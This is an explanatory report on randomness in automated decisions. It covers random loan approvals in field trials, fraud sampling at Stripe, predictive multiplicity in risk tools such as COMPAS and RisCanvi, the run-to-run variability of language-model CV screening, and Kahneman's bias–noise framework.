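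A lender can sometimes learn how its scores affect repayment without randomising them. If it knows that income's direct effect on repayment is linear, but its score rises with income along a curve, then any curve in repayment must come from the score. However, data from a deterministic score can't confirm that the direct effect is linear. An institution can also study the decisions that a score would change before it introduces the score. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) proposes this for job centres that want to use risk scores to choose who gets training. Earlier studies had found that job centres in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany assigned people to programmes more or less at random. Researchers can use those records to estimate how each programme affects different people, and then calculate how a proposed rule would change outcomes such as the gap between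 men's and women's chances of finding work. This method still relies on chance variation in caseworkers' decisions, which new records no longer contain once a fixed score controls who gets training.

Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, show how much an institution could learn from fully random decisions. Their example is an American school district that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate. If the district helps a pupil and she graduates, the original prediction looks wrong even though it was useful. The district might want accurate forecasts or as many graduates as possible, and these aims call for different decisions. Kim and Perdomo prove that, with enough data in which decisions were assigned uniformly at random, one model can yield near-optimal decisions for many such aims. However, to collect such data, a lender would have to ignore applicants'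 records altogether, and few lenders would agree to that.

Karlan and Zinman's trial of random interest rates, mentioned in the section on law, had a more limited design. All the participants were former clients with good repayment histories, according to *Estimating the Impact on the Lender's Bottom Line and Borrowers' Household Welfare*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Some of those who accepted the rate in the lender's letter then learned that they would pay an even lower one, again chosen at random. Borrowers who had accepted the same offer but paid different rates were alike on average, so any difference in their repayment came from the rate. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that the promise of cheap future loans made people repay, but weaker evidence that the current rate did. The performative effect of a high rate may therefore be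 smaller than the theory suggests, at least for proven customers. The lender could not have learned this if rates had depended only on clients' records.

### What happens to the people a lender refuses

Approving some applicants at random can also supply the repayment records that a lender lacks for people it would otherwise refuse. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) notes that courts and employers have the same problem, because a detained defendant cannot be arrested for a new crime and a rejected candidate never does the job. If the lender trains its next model only on people the last model approved, it may keep refusing a group who would have repaid.

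*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the usual way.

The scoring was clearly useful, but it also turned away good customers. Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the same share of the random sample would have passed its usual checks, and 39% of those people fell behind on their payments, then between 73% and 84% of the rest must have fallen behind. This means that between 16% and 27% of the people Monedo normally refused would have kept up their payments.

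Without random approvals, a lender will also overrate its own model. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a lender that checked its model only on accepted applicants expected about 1.4% of its new loans to go bad, but about 21% did. Their remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants many times, using each applicant's existing score to set the odds, and average the results. They tested it on the Monedo data using a common measure of accuracy, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. Checking only accepted applicants misestimated this measure by about 0.12, and the new method reduced the error to 0.01.

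This is a strong argument against randomising, because a statistical correction achieved most of what randomising would have. But Kozodoi and colleagues could tell that the correction worked only because they had random approvals to compare it with. Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants was also less useful for building a better model than for judging an existing one. Their best method raised accuracy from 0.798 to 0.817, and they conclude that the potential gains are modest.

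*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) instead estimates the risk of refused applicants from how they repay other debts, such as credit cards. This places no burden on applicants, but it gives lenders little information about people with no other credit, who are often the ones they know least about. Somebody may also repay a small credit card bill reliably but struggle with a large loan.

### Companies that approve cases at random

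Some companies are willing to pay to observe real outcomes. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation*, worked with a lender in Asia that made loans of about $450. It normally approved 44% of applications, and the borrowers it approved were richer and better educated than the applicants it refused. For three weeks it approved every application, which produced 5,999 loans. Hu and colleagues used these loans to test a model that had also learned from the files of refused applicants, and found that it increased profit by about 9% and reached more people on low incomes. Approving everyone involves no random draw, but some applicants got loans in those three weeks that they would have been refused a month earlier with the same record.

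Stripe, an online payments company, has used random approvals to check for fraud. Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, from about 2018, explains that Stripe scores each payment for risk and blocks those above a threshold. After a year its engineers retrained the model in the same way, and the new one was much worse. The old model had blocked most of the obvious fraud, so the new one had few examples of it to learn from.

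Stripe's first solution was to let through 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat gives an invented example with a million payments, of which 100,000 score above the threshold. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Since each stands for 20 similar payments, the model must have caught about 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, it caught 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The sample also shows that a fifth of the payments the model blocks are legitimate.

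Letting through the same share of payments at every score wastes money, because a payment with the highest possible score is almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore lets more payments through just above the threshold and almost none at the top. To correct for this, the engineers weight each payment by one divided by its chance of getting through, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. Manapat suggests treating the extra fraud as a budget for information, for example $10,000 a month. Stripe may not bear this cost itself, however, because the business that made the sale normally takes the loss when a cardholder disputes a payment.

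Employers could learn about unfamiliar applicants without randomising scores. In *Hiring as Exploration*, the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman studied applications to a large American company and designed a model that gave extra points to candidates for whom its predictions were less certain. On past data, it selected better candidates for interview than the company's recruiters had, and a more diverse group. An ordinary model, trained only to pick the applicants most likely to be hired, also improved on the recruiters but selected far fewer black and Hispanic applicants. The bonus for uncertainty is a fixed rule, so two identical applicants on the same day get the same score. But without a random comparison group, the employer can be less sure what effect the bonus had.

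### Karlan and Zinman's two experiments

Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran the best-known trials of random loan approval. They wanted to know whether borrowers repay and how getting a loan changes their lives. Researchers cannot measure that change when a deterministic score decides who gets a loan, because everyone it approves has a better record than everyone it refuses.

| | South Africa, 2004 | Philippines, 2006–07 |
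|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the draw | 787 | 1,601 |
| How they qualified | Loan officers had refused them, but not as hopeless cases | They scored 31 to 59 out of 100 |
| Chance that the computer said yes | 25% with lower credit scores, 50% with higher ones | 60% with scores of 31–45, 85% with scores of 46–59 |
| Approved by the computer | 325 | 1,272 |
| Share of those who got the loan | 53% | 72% |
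| Typical loan | $127 for four months, at 200% a year | $220 for 13 weeks, at over 60% a year |
| People surveyed | 626, after 6 to 12 months | 1,113, after 11 to 22 months |

The South African trial took place at eight branches of a lender that gave cash loans to the working poor. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, report that the lender's managers agreed to the trial because they suspected their staff of being too strict. Loan officers divided the applicants they refused into hopeless and marginal cases. For each marginal case, the computer displayed "approve" or "still reject" at random. The officers were supposed to follow this decision, but their pay depended partly on repayment, and they lent to only about half of the applicants the computer approved.

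Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer had approved with everyone it had refused, whether or not they got a loan, because the officers' choices were not random. Applicants the computer had approved were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job at the time of the survey, 7 points more likely to be above the poverty line and 6 points less likely to live in a household where someone had recently gone hungry. One likely reason is that the loans helped people keep getting to work when, for example, their car broke down. But the approved applicants' mental health was somewhat worse, mainly because of stress. J-PAL adds that men reported fewer symptoms of depression despite the extra stress. Only about half of the applicants the computer approved had borrowed, so the effects on borrowers were roughly twice as large.

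The lender gained too. Borrowers fully repaid 71.5% of the randomly prompted loans, compared with 76.4% of the lender's ordinary loans to new customers. The prompted loans still made a profit, though a smaller one, which suggests that the managers had been right about their staff.

For *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, Karlan and Zinman worked with First Macro Bank, which lent to small traders around Manila. The bank's software refused applicants who scored below 31, approved those who scored above 59, and decided at random for those in between. About three-quarters of applicants fell in the middle range, so the random choice did much more than break ties.

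The results were less encouraging than in South Africa. Applicants whom the computer approved borrowed more, but they ended up with fewer businesses and 0.27 fewer paid employees each, a fall of about 31%. They scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing, although that difference could easily be due to chance. But they were 10 percentage points more likely to say that family or friends could lend them 10,000 pesos (about $220) in an emergency. About a third of borrowers paid late at some point, and the bank wrote off 7.4% of the loans.

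The two trials may have had different results because the South African borrowers had jobs and the Filipino borrowers ran businesses. A lender that judged its loans only by repayment would have missed the difference.

The Philippine trial also shows that staff can tamper with a random draw. At a ninth branch, an officer found the software's files and changed which applicants it had approved. The researchers noticed when they checked the approval rate, and dropped the branch from the study.

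### Applicants as experimental subjects

In both trials, the applicants did not know that chance had affected their result. The loan officers in the Philippines and the surveyors did not know either. Karlan and Zinman had a scientific reason for this, since someone who knows she lost a draw may behave differently from someone who thinks the bank judged her a poor risk. But it meant that nobody could decline to take part, and a refused applicant with a score of 58 might wrongly conclude that she was not creditworthy.

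The main objection is that the institution harms some people to learn something that will help others. In the Philippines, 15% of the applicants who scored 46 to 59 were refused a loan that the bank was prepared to give to the other 85%. Approval can also do harm. Borrowers who defaulted in South Africa faced frequent calls from collection agents, court summonses and deductions from their wages, and two-thirds of Monedo's random borrowers fell seriously behind. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention concern for users' welfare as one reason companies might not randomise predictions. They cite Facebook's experiment on users' emotions, which altered what hundreds of thousands of people saw and caused an outcry when it became public in 2014.

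Defenders of randomising can reply that a deterministic score harms people too. If between 16% and 27% of the people Monedo refused would have repaid, the score was wrongly denying them credit, and would have continued to do so without random approvals. Doctors may similarly randomise a treatment when experts disagree about whether it works, but patients give consent, and a trial stops early if one treatment proves clearly worse.

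People seem to hold experiments to a higher standard than ordinary policies. In 2019 Michelle Meyer, Patrick Heck and colleagues reported 16 studies in which they described to participants either two policies or an experiment that randomly assigned people to one or the other. Many participants found both policies acceptable but objected to the experiment. The objection may be irrational, since everyone in the experiment gets one of the two policies. But participants may also have distrusted an institution that admitted it did not know which policy was better.

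An institution can reduce the harm by randomising only near the cut-off. A lender is least sure about applicants there, so it gives up little by leaving them to chance, and each of them could easily have got either answer under a slightly different model. Stripe similarly lets fewer payments through at higher fraud scores. However, a lender that randomises only near the cut-off learns nothing about people far below it. If its model badly underrates a group, such as recent immigrants with little credit history, their scores may all be too low for any of them to be included in the randomisation.

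Another safeguard is to use chance only in the applicant's favour, as the South African trial did. Everyone in its draw had already been refused, so those who lost were no worse off. This doesn't limit what a lender can learn about repayment, because it already sees how the people it approves repay. It can also still study how loans affect people's lives, by comparing the winners with the refused applicants who lost the draw. However, a loan can leave the borrower worse off. The lender could reduce this risk by capping the size of the random loans or waiving its late fees on them.

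A lender can also keep the number of random approvals small. If it approves 200 people below its cut-off at random and 75% of them default, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 2,000 people it would be about 2 points. The smaller sample is enough for many purposes, and it gives a tenth as many people loans they probably can't repay.

The least intrusive option is to choose at random between two equally good scores, as in a 2022 admissions experiment that randomised applicants between two models. No applicant then gets a score known to be worse. But this only yields information about people whom the models score differently, so it can't show how people rejected by both models would have done.

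None of these safeguards provides consent. A lender could tell all applicants in advance that it approves a small number of loans at random, without saying which. Much of the objection to Karlan and Zinman's design is about secrecy, and this disclosure would answer that part, though it would weaken the study slightly.

### Comparing people just either side of a cut-off

Researchers can sometimes learn about a deterministic score by comparing people just above and below its cut-off. With a cut-off of 650, applicants at 649 are nearly the same as those at 651, so if their lives differ sharply afterwards, the decision is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

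Suppose a lender charges 18% interest to borrowers who score below 700 and 12% to everyone else. Of the borrowers who score 695 to 699, 9% default, compared with 6% of those who score 700 to 704. Elsewhere on the scale, the default rate falls by about half a percentage point for every five points of score, so differences in the borrowers' records account for about half a percentage point of the gap. The lower interest rate probably accounts for the other 2.5 percentage points.

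This requires no experiment, and people with the same record get the same score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that it can also solve the identification problem. If the effect of the score simply adds to the effect of the record, the jump at the cut-off measures the effect of the score for everybody. If the two interact, for instance because high interest hurts poor borrowers more, the jump measures it only for people near the cut-off. The example above gives little evidence about what would happen to borrowers at 600 if they paid 12%.

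The method also cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid, because the people at 649 never got a loan. The lender can only compare their later incomes or other debts with those of people at 651. The method needs a sharp jump, so it fails if the interest rate changes smoothly with the score. If something else changes at the same point, such as the credit limit, the lender cannot separate the two effects.

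The comparison is also unreliable if people can control which side of the cut-off they land on. If some applicants know about the cut-off and pay off a small debt to move from 648 to 651, the people just above it will tend to be better informed and more determined than those just below. Loan officers who override the score can cause the same problem. A random draw avoids this because nobody chooses the result. Sometimes a researcher can instead use chance that already exists, such as whether a case goes to a strict or a lenient judge.

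### Noise against gaming and noise for privacy

Adding noise to scores reduces the incentive to manipulate them. Under a fixed cut-off of 650, gaining 10 points takes an applicant at 640 from certain refusal to certain approval. With the noise used in earlier sections, which has a standard deviation of 10, the same gain raises her chance of approval from 16% to 50%. If gaining the points costs her $200, the loan must be worth more than $200 to her to justify the expense under the fixed cut-off, and more than about $590 with noise.

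However, the noise gives some applicants a new reason to manipulate their scores. An applicant at 660 would be certain of approval without noise, but with it she can raise her chance from 84% to 98% by gaining 10 points. Noise weakens the incentive to manipulate for applicants just below the cut-off and spreads it over more people. It also weakens the incentive to do things the lender wants, such as paying off debts.

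In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), the computer scientists Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg proved that the best rule for classifying people accurately, without making qualified applicants waste money on improving their records, must sometimes be random. In many cases the best rule raises the chance of approval so gradually as an applicant's record improves that nobody finds it worthwhile to manipulate. But they also found that such a rule is unstable, because once applicants have stopped manipulating, the lender would do better to return to a fixed cut-off. The rule therefore works only if applicants believe the lender won't do this.

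Privacy provides a weaker reason to randomise individual scores. A model trained on people's records can leak information about them, because someone who studies its scores may be able to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that, for any possible set of results S,

P(result in S with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it),

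and the same with the two sides swapped. The smaller the number ε, the less the results reveal. A common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a bell curve and has longer tails. If one person's record can change any score by at most 1 point and ε is 0.1, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 14 points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that noise of this kind also reveals the effect of the score, so a lender that added it for privacy could learn from it at no extra cost.

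But a lender can add noise once, while training the model, and then use that model for everyone instead of adding fresh noise to each applicant's score. This gives the people in the training data the same kind of protection, and two applicants with the same record still get the same score. With fresh noise, an outsider who requests the same score many times can average the answers and remove most of the noise.

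## How constant automated scores really are

The objections to adding noise usually assume that identical people would otherwise get identical scores. A deterministic score guarantees this as long as the institution keeps one model and feeds it the same data. But an applicant's score may still depend on things unrelated to her, such as which of several equally good models the developer kept or which company sold the lender its scores. If a language model scores her application, scoring it again may produce a different number.

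### Equally accurate models that refuse different people

A developer fits a scoring model to a sample of past borrowers, and the sample affects individual scores even when it hardly affects overall accuracy. Suppose 20 people in the sample resemble an applicant, and in the long run half of such people default. One sample might contain 8 defaulters among the 20 and another 12, so one model would put her risk near 40% and the other near 60%. Many training methods also start from random weights, or use a random part of the data at each step, so changing the random seed produces a slightly different model. The developer must also decide how to fill in missing entries, how to group ages and how complicated a model to allow. Ganesh and colleagues point out that developers make some of these choices for a reason and others only because they are customary.

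Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, so accuracy tests don't settle which one to keep. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people in four groups of 25. A linear model, which adds up weighted facts as a scorecard does, can classify any three of the groups correctly but never all four. Each of the four best models classifies 75 people correctly and gets a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and one of the four misclassifies each person.

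They then looked for the same problem in real data on American offenders, including people whom Florida courts had scored with a commercial risk tool, COMPAS. They treated any linear model within one percentage point of the best one's accuracy as equally good. For 44% of the Florida defendants, at least one of these models reversed the best model's prediction of whether they would be arrested again. One of these models alone reversed 17% of the predictions. Even the best model was wrong about a third of the time, so other models could often make different predictions and still be nearly as accurate.

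These figures are worst cases. The 44% includes everyone whose result even one model in the set reverses, and Marx and colleagues used a search designed to find such models. When they instead trained 1,100 ordinary models with different settings, 10% of the defendants got conflicting predictions, and switching to any one alternative model changed the prediction for at most 7%.

Conflicting predictions also affect some groups more than others. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, Marx and colleagues found them for 73% of black defendants and 37% of white ones. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) examines risk estimates instead of yes-or-no predictions, and in data on rearrest the share of people affected was 98% among Hispanic defendants, 49% among white ones and 39% among black ones. A group may be affected more because the data contain few of its members, but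 black defendants were affected more than white ones in the first study and less in the second, so the pattern also depends on the outcome and the measure.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, trained 253 decision trees to predict whether Americans had jobs. Trees trained on the same 7,000 people with different random seeds and settings disagreed about fewer individuals than trees trained on resampled or entirely new data. A developer who tests only a few seeds will therefore underestimate how much the result depends on chance. But the study counted models as comparable even if they were up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, which is a generous allowance.

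### A prison tool in use since 2009

A study of RisCanvi, software that Catalan prisons have used for more than 15 years, found much less disagreement. Staff record 43 facts about an inmate, it rates the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, and judges consider the rating when deciding on parole. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 new models of nearly equal accuracy.

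Two of these models, picked at random, agreed on 91% of inmates, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. By the paper's formula, if each model were wrong about 35% of inmates, the average agreement between two models could be as low as 54%. The models gave very different weights to the same facts, yet they mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people near the cut-off.

Part of the difference from the COMPAS data comes from the method. Singh and Castillo trained a set of models and compared them, but did not search for a model that would reverse a particular inmate's result. They also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise an inmate's risk score, which ruled out some models that would otherwise have qualified. The study covers only simple scorecards in one prison system, but it shows that having many good models doesn't always make individual scores arbitrary.

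Constant scores can still be inaccurate. The RisCanvi model in use was deterministic, but it failed to flag 84% of the inmates released in 2019 who returned to prison.

### Bureaus, suppliers and new versions

American lenders buy credit scores from three national bureaus, whose files on the same person often differ because lenders need not report to all three. In 2002 the Consumer Federation of America and the National Credit Reporting Association examined about 500,000 files of mortgage applicants. The highest and lowest of a person's three scores were 41 points apart on average, and at least 50 points apart for 29% of people. To produce the same average gap among three scores, a lender would have to add random noise with a standard deviation of about 24 points, more than twice that in this report's main example.

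A person's credit score depends on the scoring model as well as the credit file. In 2012 the CFPB compared several models on 200,000 files from each credit bureau. The models ranked most consumers similarly, but any two of them placed 19% to 24% of consumers one credit category apart and 1% to 3% two or more categories apart.

Two people with the same financial history can get different decisions because their lenders use different bureaus or scores. Unlike a random draw, a gap between bureaus may have a cause that the consumer can find and correct, such as a debt that one bureau wrongly lists. Mortgage lenders have long reduced the effect of these gaps by obtaining scores from all three bureaus and using the middle one.

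There are similar differences between the screening products that employers buy. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) gave several AI models the same 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of writing text, were equally accurate at separating suitable from unsuitable candidates. But GPT-6.1 Sol passed 37% of the pairs and Jev passed nearly half. A borderline candidate's result could therefore depend on which model the employer had bought.

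A new version of a scoring tool can also change a person's score. Catalan inmates are supposed to be reassessed with RisCanvi every six months, and Singh and Castillo warn that an update between two assessments could deprive them of credit for progress in rehabilitation.

### The same CV, read seven times

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and usually picks each piece by a weighted random draw. An employer who submits the same CV twice can therefore get two different scores without having chosen to randomise. Some suppliers let customers reduce the randomness through a setting called temperature, but the reasoning models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested accept only the default.

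They scored 572 real CVs for 11 jobs, seven times each, using the same instructions. For each job, they averaged each CV's seven scores to find the five best candidates, then counted how many of those five were missing from the top five in each run. They tested accuracy on the separate set of 1,759 pairs.

| System | Typical variation in one CV's score, out of 100 | Share of the shortlist that changed | Chance of ranking a suitable pair above an unsuitable one |
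|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 29.6% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 18.3% | 64% |
| Jev | 0.5 points | 2.9% | 63% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 52% |

On average, nearly one of the five names on each shortlist changed from run to run with GPT-6.1 Sol, and about one and a half with GPT-6 Luna. The scores moved little, and GPT-6.1 Sol's verdict on whether a candidate was suitable changed in only 1.7% of cases. But many candidates had tied or nearly equal scores, so small changes were enough to alter the top five. In effect, the employer was choosing among the close candidates by a lottery whose odds nobody had set or measured.

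Laya, an open model that also returns probabilities, gave the same score every time, but it was hardly better than guessing at identifying suitable candidates. Adding a single line to a CV, such as a name or a gender, also pushed 12% to 24% of its shortlisted candidates out of the top five. Jev did much better. It was nearly as stable as Laya and about as accurate as the two GPT models. A system can therefore often be both capable and constant.

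Results can also depend on how the employer asks the question. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that the order of two CVs affects which one a language model picks.

### The same facts in different words

Two applicants with the same qualifications rarely write the same CV. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced each CV in five versions. Some versions were wordier or more polished, and others had a scrambled layout or used paragraphs instead of bullet points. A program checked that each version kept the same facts. Depending on the model, 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates came out differently when the presentation changed.

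Those figures probably overstate the problem for employers, because the models were small and open and the candidates were synthetic. Also, about a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, and a change from a tie to a narrow preference counted as a reversal. Simple keyword matching reversed only 4% to 5% of comparisons, but it ranked the stronger candidate higher less than half the time.

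The figure was smaller for consumer complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite each of 1,000 complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, education, wealth and home area. Jev and two older OpenAI models then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Other AI systems checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged some for changing important facts, but the differences persisted among the unflagged ones.

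Changes to relevant facts affected the systems' decisions at least 49 times as much as changes in style did. The rate of monetary remedies differed between social groups by no more than half a percentage point. Most of the variation was not a bias against any group, so an audit that compared only group averages would have missed it.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For one of the OpenAI models, this removed about 90% of the gaps by education and wealth but did not make individual decisions steadier.

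### Whether a fixed seed gives equal treatment

An institution can make its system repeatable by recording the seed and keeping the trained model. Two people with the same record have the same chances before the developer picks the seed and get the same result afterwards. Separate draws for each person cannot guarantee the same result.

But the seed may still have decided an applicant's case. Suppose 60 of 100 equally good seeds would have produced a model that approved her. She had a 40% risk of refusal, and the developer's choice of seed settled the outcome before she applied. Ganesh and colleagues borrow a comparison between this hidden randomness and a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin. The applicant doesn't know that chance played a part, and if the model refuses her, it will refuse her every time she applies with the same record until the lender changes the model.

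*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) rejects the charge of arbitrariness. It follows the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman in counting a model as arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, and any model about as accurate as the best one serves them. This is a good defence against the charge that the lender acted irrationally, but it doesn't favour a fixed seed over a lottery, because a lender that picked among the same models at random for each applicant would serve its purposes equally well.

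A fixed seed can also hide a choice that wasn't random, because a developer may train a hundred models with different seeds and keep one after seeing the results. Ganesh and colleagues warn that developers can use this freedom to find a model that passes a fairness test without being any fairer in practice. Committing to the seed before training would prevent this, as it would in a lottery.

A fixed seed achieves less with language models. Even if the supplier allows one, a small change in wording can change the answer. The employer could store the first score for each CV, so that nobody gets a better score by resubmitting the same file. But two equally qualified people who write different CVs would still get separate draws, much as with the hashing method described earlier.

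### Averaging, favouring the applicant and abstaining

More accurate prediction reduces disagreement between equally good models. In medical data, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that larger models disagreed less when they were also more accurate, but that extra size alone made little difference. Where accuracy can't be improved further, the institution needs a rule for the remaining disagreements. The table shows how four rules would treat applicants, depending on how many of 100 equally good models approve them.

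| Models that approve | Keep one model, picked at random | Follow the majority | Abstain if at least 20 models dissent | Approve if any model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95% chance of approval | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 55 | 55% chance | Approve | Refer to a person | Approve |
| 45 | 45% chance | Refuse | Refer to a person | Approve |
| 5 | 5% chance | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

A majority vote among a small number of models, or an average of their scores, is enough to settle the clear cases. If 80% of all possible models would approve an applicant, a vote among 11 of them approves her about 99% of the time. If only 55% would, a vote among 11 approves her 63% of the time and a vote among 101 about 84%, so another developer's vote could still go the other way in the closest cases. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) describes a standard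 rule that breaks ties at random.

Averaging also keeps any mistakes that all the models share, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found with chest X-rays, and it makes reasons harder to give because no single scorecard produced the result. For language models, though, averaging is an obvious improvement. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues paid, scoring a CV seven times with GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 7 cents. If the runs are independent, averaging them would cut the typical variation from 1.4 points to about 0.5, which is Jev's level. Averaging over different wordings may help less. When Priest averaged decisions across three standard styles, disagreements about money fell by less than one percentage point.

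Singh and Castillo recommend that when the 78 models disagree about an inmate, the inmate should get the lowest risk score that any of them produces, on the principle that doubt should count in a defendant's favour. They describe this as an appeal that succeeds automatically. Each score still comes from one readable scorecard, although the scorecard varies between inmates.

On the 2019 releases, this rule wrongly flagged 28% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43% for a single scorecard of the same type. It was also right more often overall (71% against 65%), and it beat voting and random choice on a measure that weights both kinds of error equally. But it missed 31% of the people who returned to prison, compared with 17% for the single scorecard.

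Some of this success may not carry over to other settings. Only 29% of the people released in 2019 returned to prison, which favours a rule that leans towards low risk. Also, the training data for the years just before 2019 included only people who had reoffended, because researchers could not yet confirm that the others had stayed out. That pushed the models towards high scores, and the lowest-risk rule partly corrected for it. Singh and Castillo reply that any newly trained model would have the same gap in its data.

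The rule also becomes more lenient as the developer adds models, since each new one can lower a score but never raise it. An institution would have to fix the set of models in advance and justify its size. The case for leniency is strongest where a high score leads to punishment. A lender that approved anyone with one favourable model in a hundred would make many loans that borrowers could not repay, and a university with limited places could not admit everyone whom some model favoured. For limited places, the closest equivalent is Jain and colleagues' lottery among the people on whom models disagree.

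A system that abstains gives no answer when its models disagree and passes the case to a person. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that suppliers tell a system's users how much the models disagree about each individual. Their measure, the conflict ratio, is the share of models in the minority, so it runs from 0 when all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. They argue that this would help suppliers meet the EU AI Act's duty to report accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", though a supplier might comply by reporting on groups alone. They acknowledge that checking every affected individual goes beyond what the Act requires of users.

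In the Catalan data, at least one model disagreed with the others in about 30% of cases, which suggests how much work referral might create. A higher threshold would leave fewer cases for review but let more disputed scores through. Referral rates could also differ by ethnicity. In the rearrest data, a court that referred everyone whose risk estimate could change substantially would send nearly all Hispanic defendants to human review but only about half of white defendants. Priest detected no such gap between social groups when uncertain complaints went to a person.

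Most members of the public in Meyer and colleagues' survey wanted a human expert to decide when models disagreed. This would make the results more consistent only if experts agreed with one another about the same case more often than the models did.

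## How much human decision-makers differ on the same case

Experts often disagree about the same case. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that institutions should treat this as a serious fault.

They regard noise as an injustice in itself, even when no group suffers from it more than another. In an interview for a University of Chicago podcast, Sunstein compared it to being struck by lightning, because a defendant who happens to get a harsh judge may spend extra years in prison for reasons unconnected with his crime. He also objects that opposite mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. If some doctors are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, the hospital sends sick patients home and also pays for needless tests on healthy ones.

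Their remedies include averaging several independent judgements, giving decision-makers guidelines and, most thorough of all, letting an algorithm decide. Sunstein told the podcast that algorithms give the same answer every time, which is true of a deterministic score but not of most language models. Sunstein (2022) extends the argument to government agencies in *Governing by Algorithm?*, though he accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data reflect past discrimination.

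### Bias, noise and their parts

Kahneman and his co-authors measure error by squaring each mistake and taking the average. When a case has a right answer,

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Here bias is the average mistake and noise is the standard deviation of the mistakes. Slides from the National Academies compare estimates that all miss by 3.16 in the same direction with estimates that are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3.16. Both sets have an average squared error of 10. Five estimates that miss by −4, −3, 0, 3 and 4 are an example of the second kind.

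Noise has three parts. Level noise arises because some people are generally more severe than others. Pattern noise arises because people weigh particular cases differently, as when one judge is hard on fraud and another on robbery. Occasion noise is the variation within one person, who may judge the same case differently on another day. The squares of the three add up to the square of the total noise.

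Suppose three loan officers estimate the chance that each of two applicants will default.

| | Applicant X (true risk 20%) | Applicant Y (true risk 30%) | Officer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Ben | 14% | 40% | 27% |
| Carla | 32% | 34% | 33% |
| All three | 22% | 32% | 27% |

The true average is 25%, so the officers' overall average is off by 2 points, and this bias adds 4 to the average squared error. Ben's average matches the group's, while the other two officers' averages are 6 points below and 6 points above it, so differences in severity add 24. Ben puts X 8 points lower and Y 8 points higher than the group does. After adjusting for severity, Ana and Carla each differ from the group by 4 points, in one direction for X and the other for Y. These differences in weighing add 32. If every estimate also moves up or down by 2 points depending on the day, that adds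 another 4.

The officers' average squared error is 64, so their typical error is 8 points. Removing the bias would lower the typical error only to about 7.7, whereas removing the noise would lower it to 2. A formula that overstated everybody's risk by 5 points would have an average squared error of 25, well below the officers'. Deliberately adding a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 to a score would raise its average squared error by 100.

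The formula treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad, which a patient or a refused borrower may not accept. It also requires a known right answer. Nobody knows the correct sentence for a bank robbery, so studies of sentencing can measure how much judges differ but not how far their sentences are from the correct one.

### Noise audits in companies

A noise audit gives several people the same case and compares their answers. Kahneman told Contagious, a marketing magazine, that he came up with the idea while consulting for a large insurance company. Many of its underwriters set prices for the same realistic cases, and its executives typically guessed that two underwriters picked at random would differ by about 10%.

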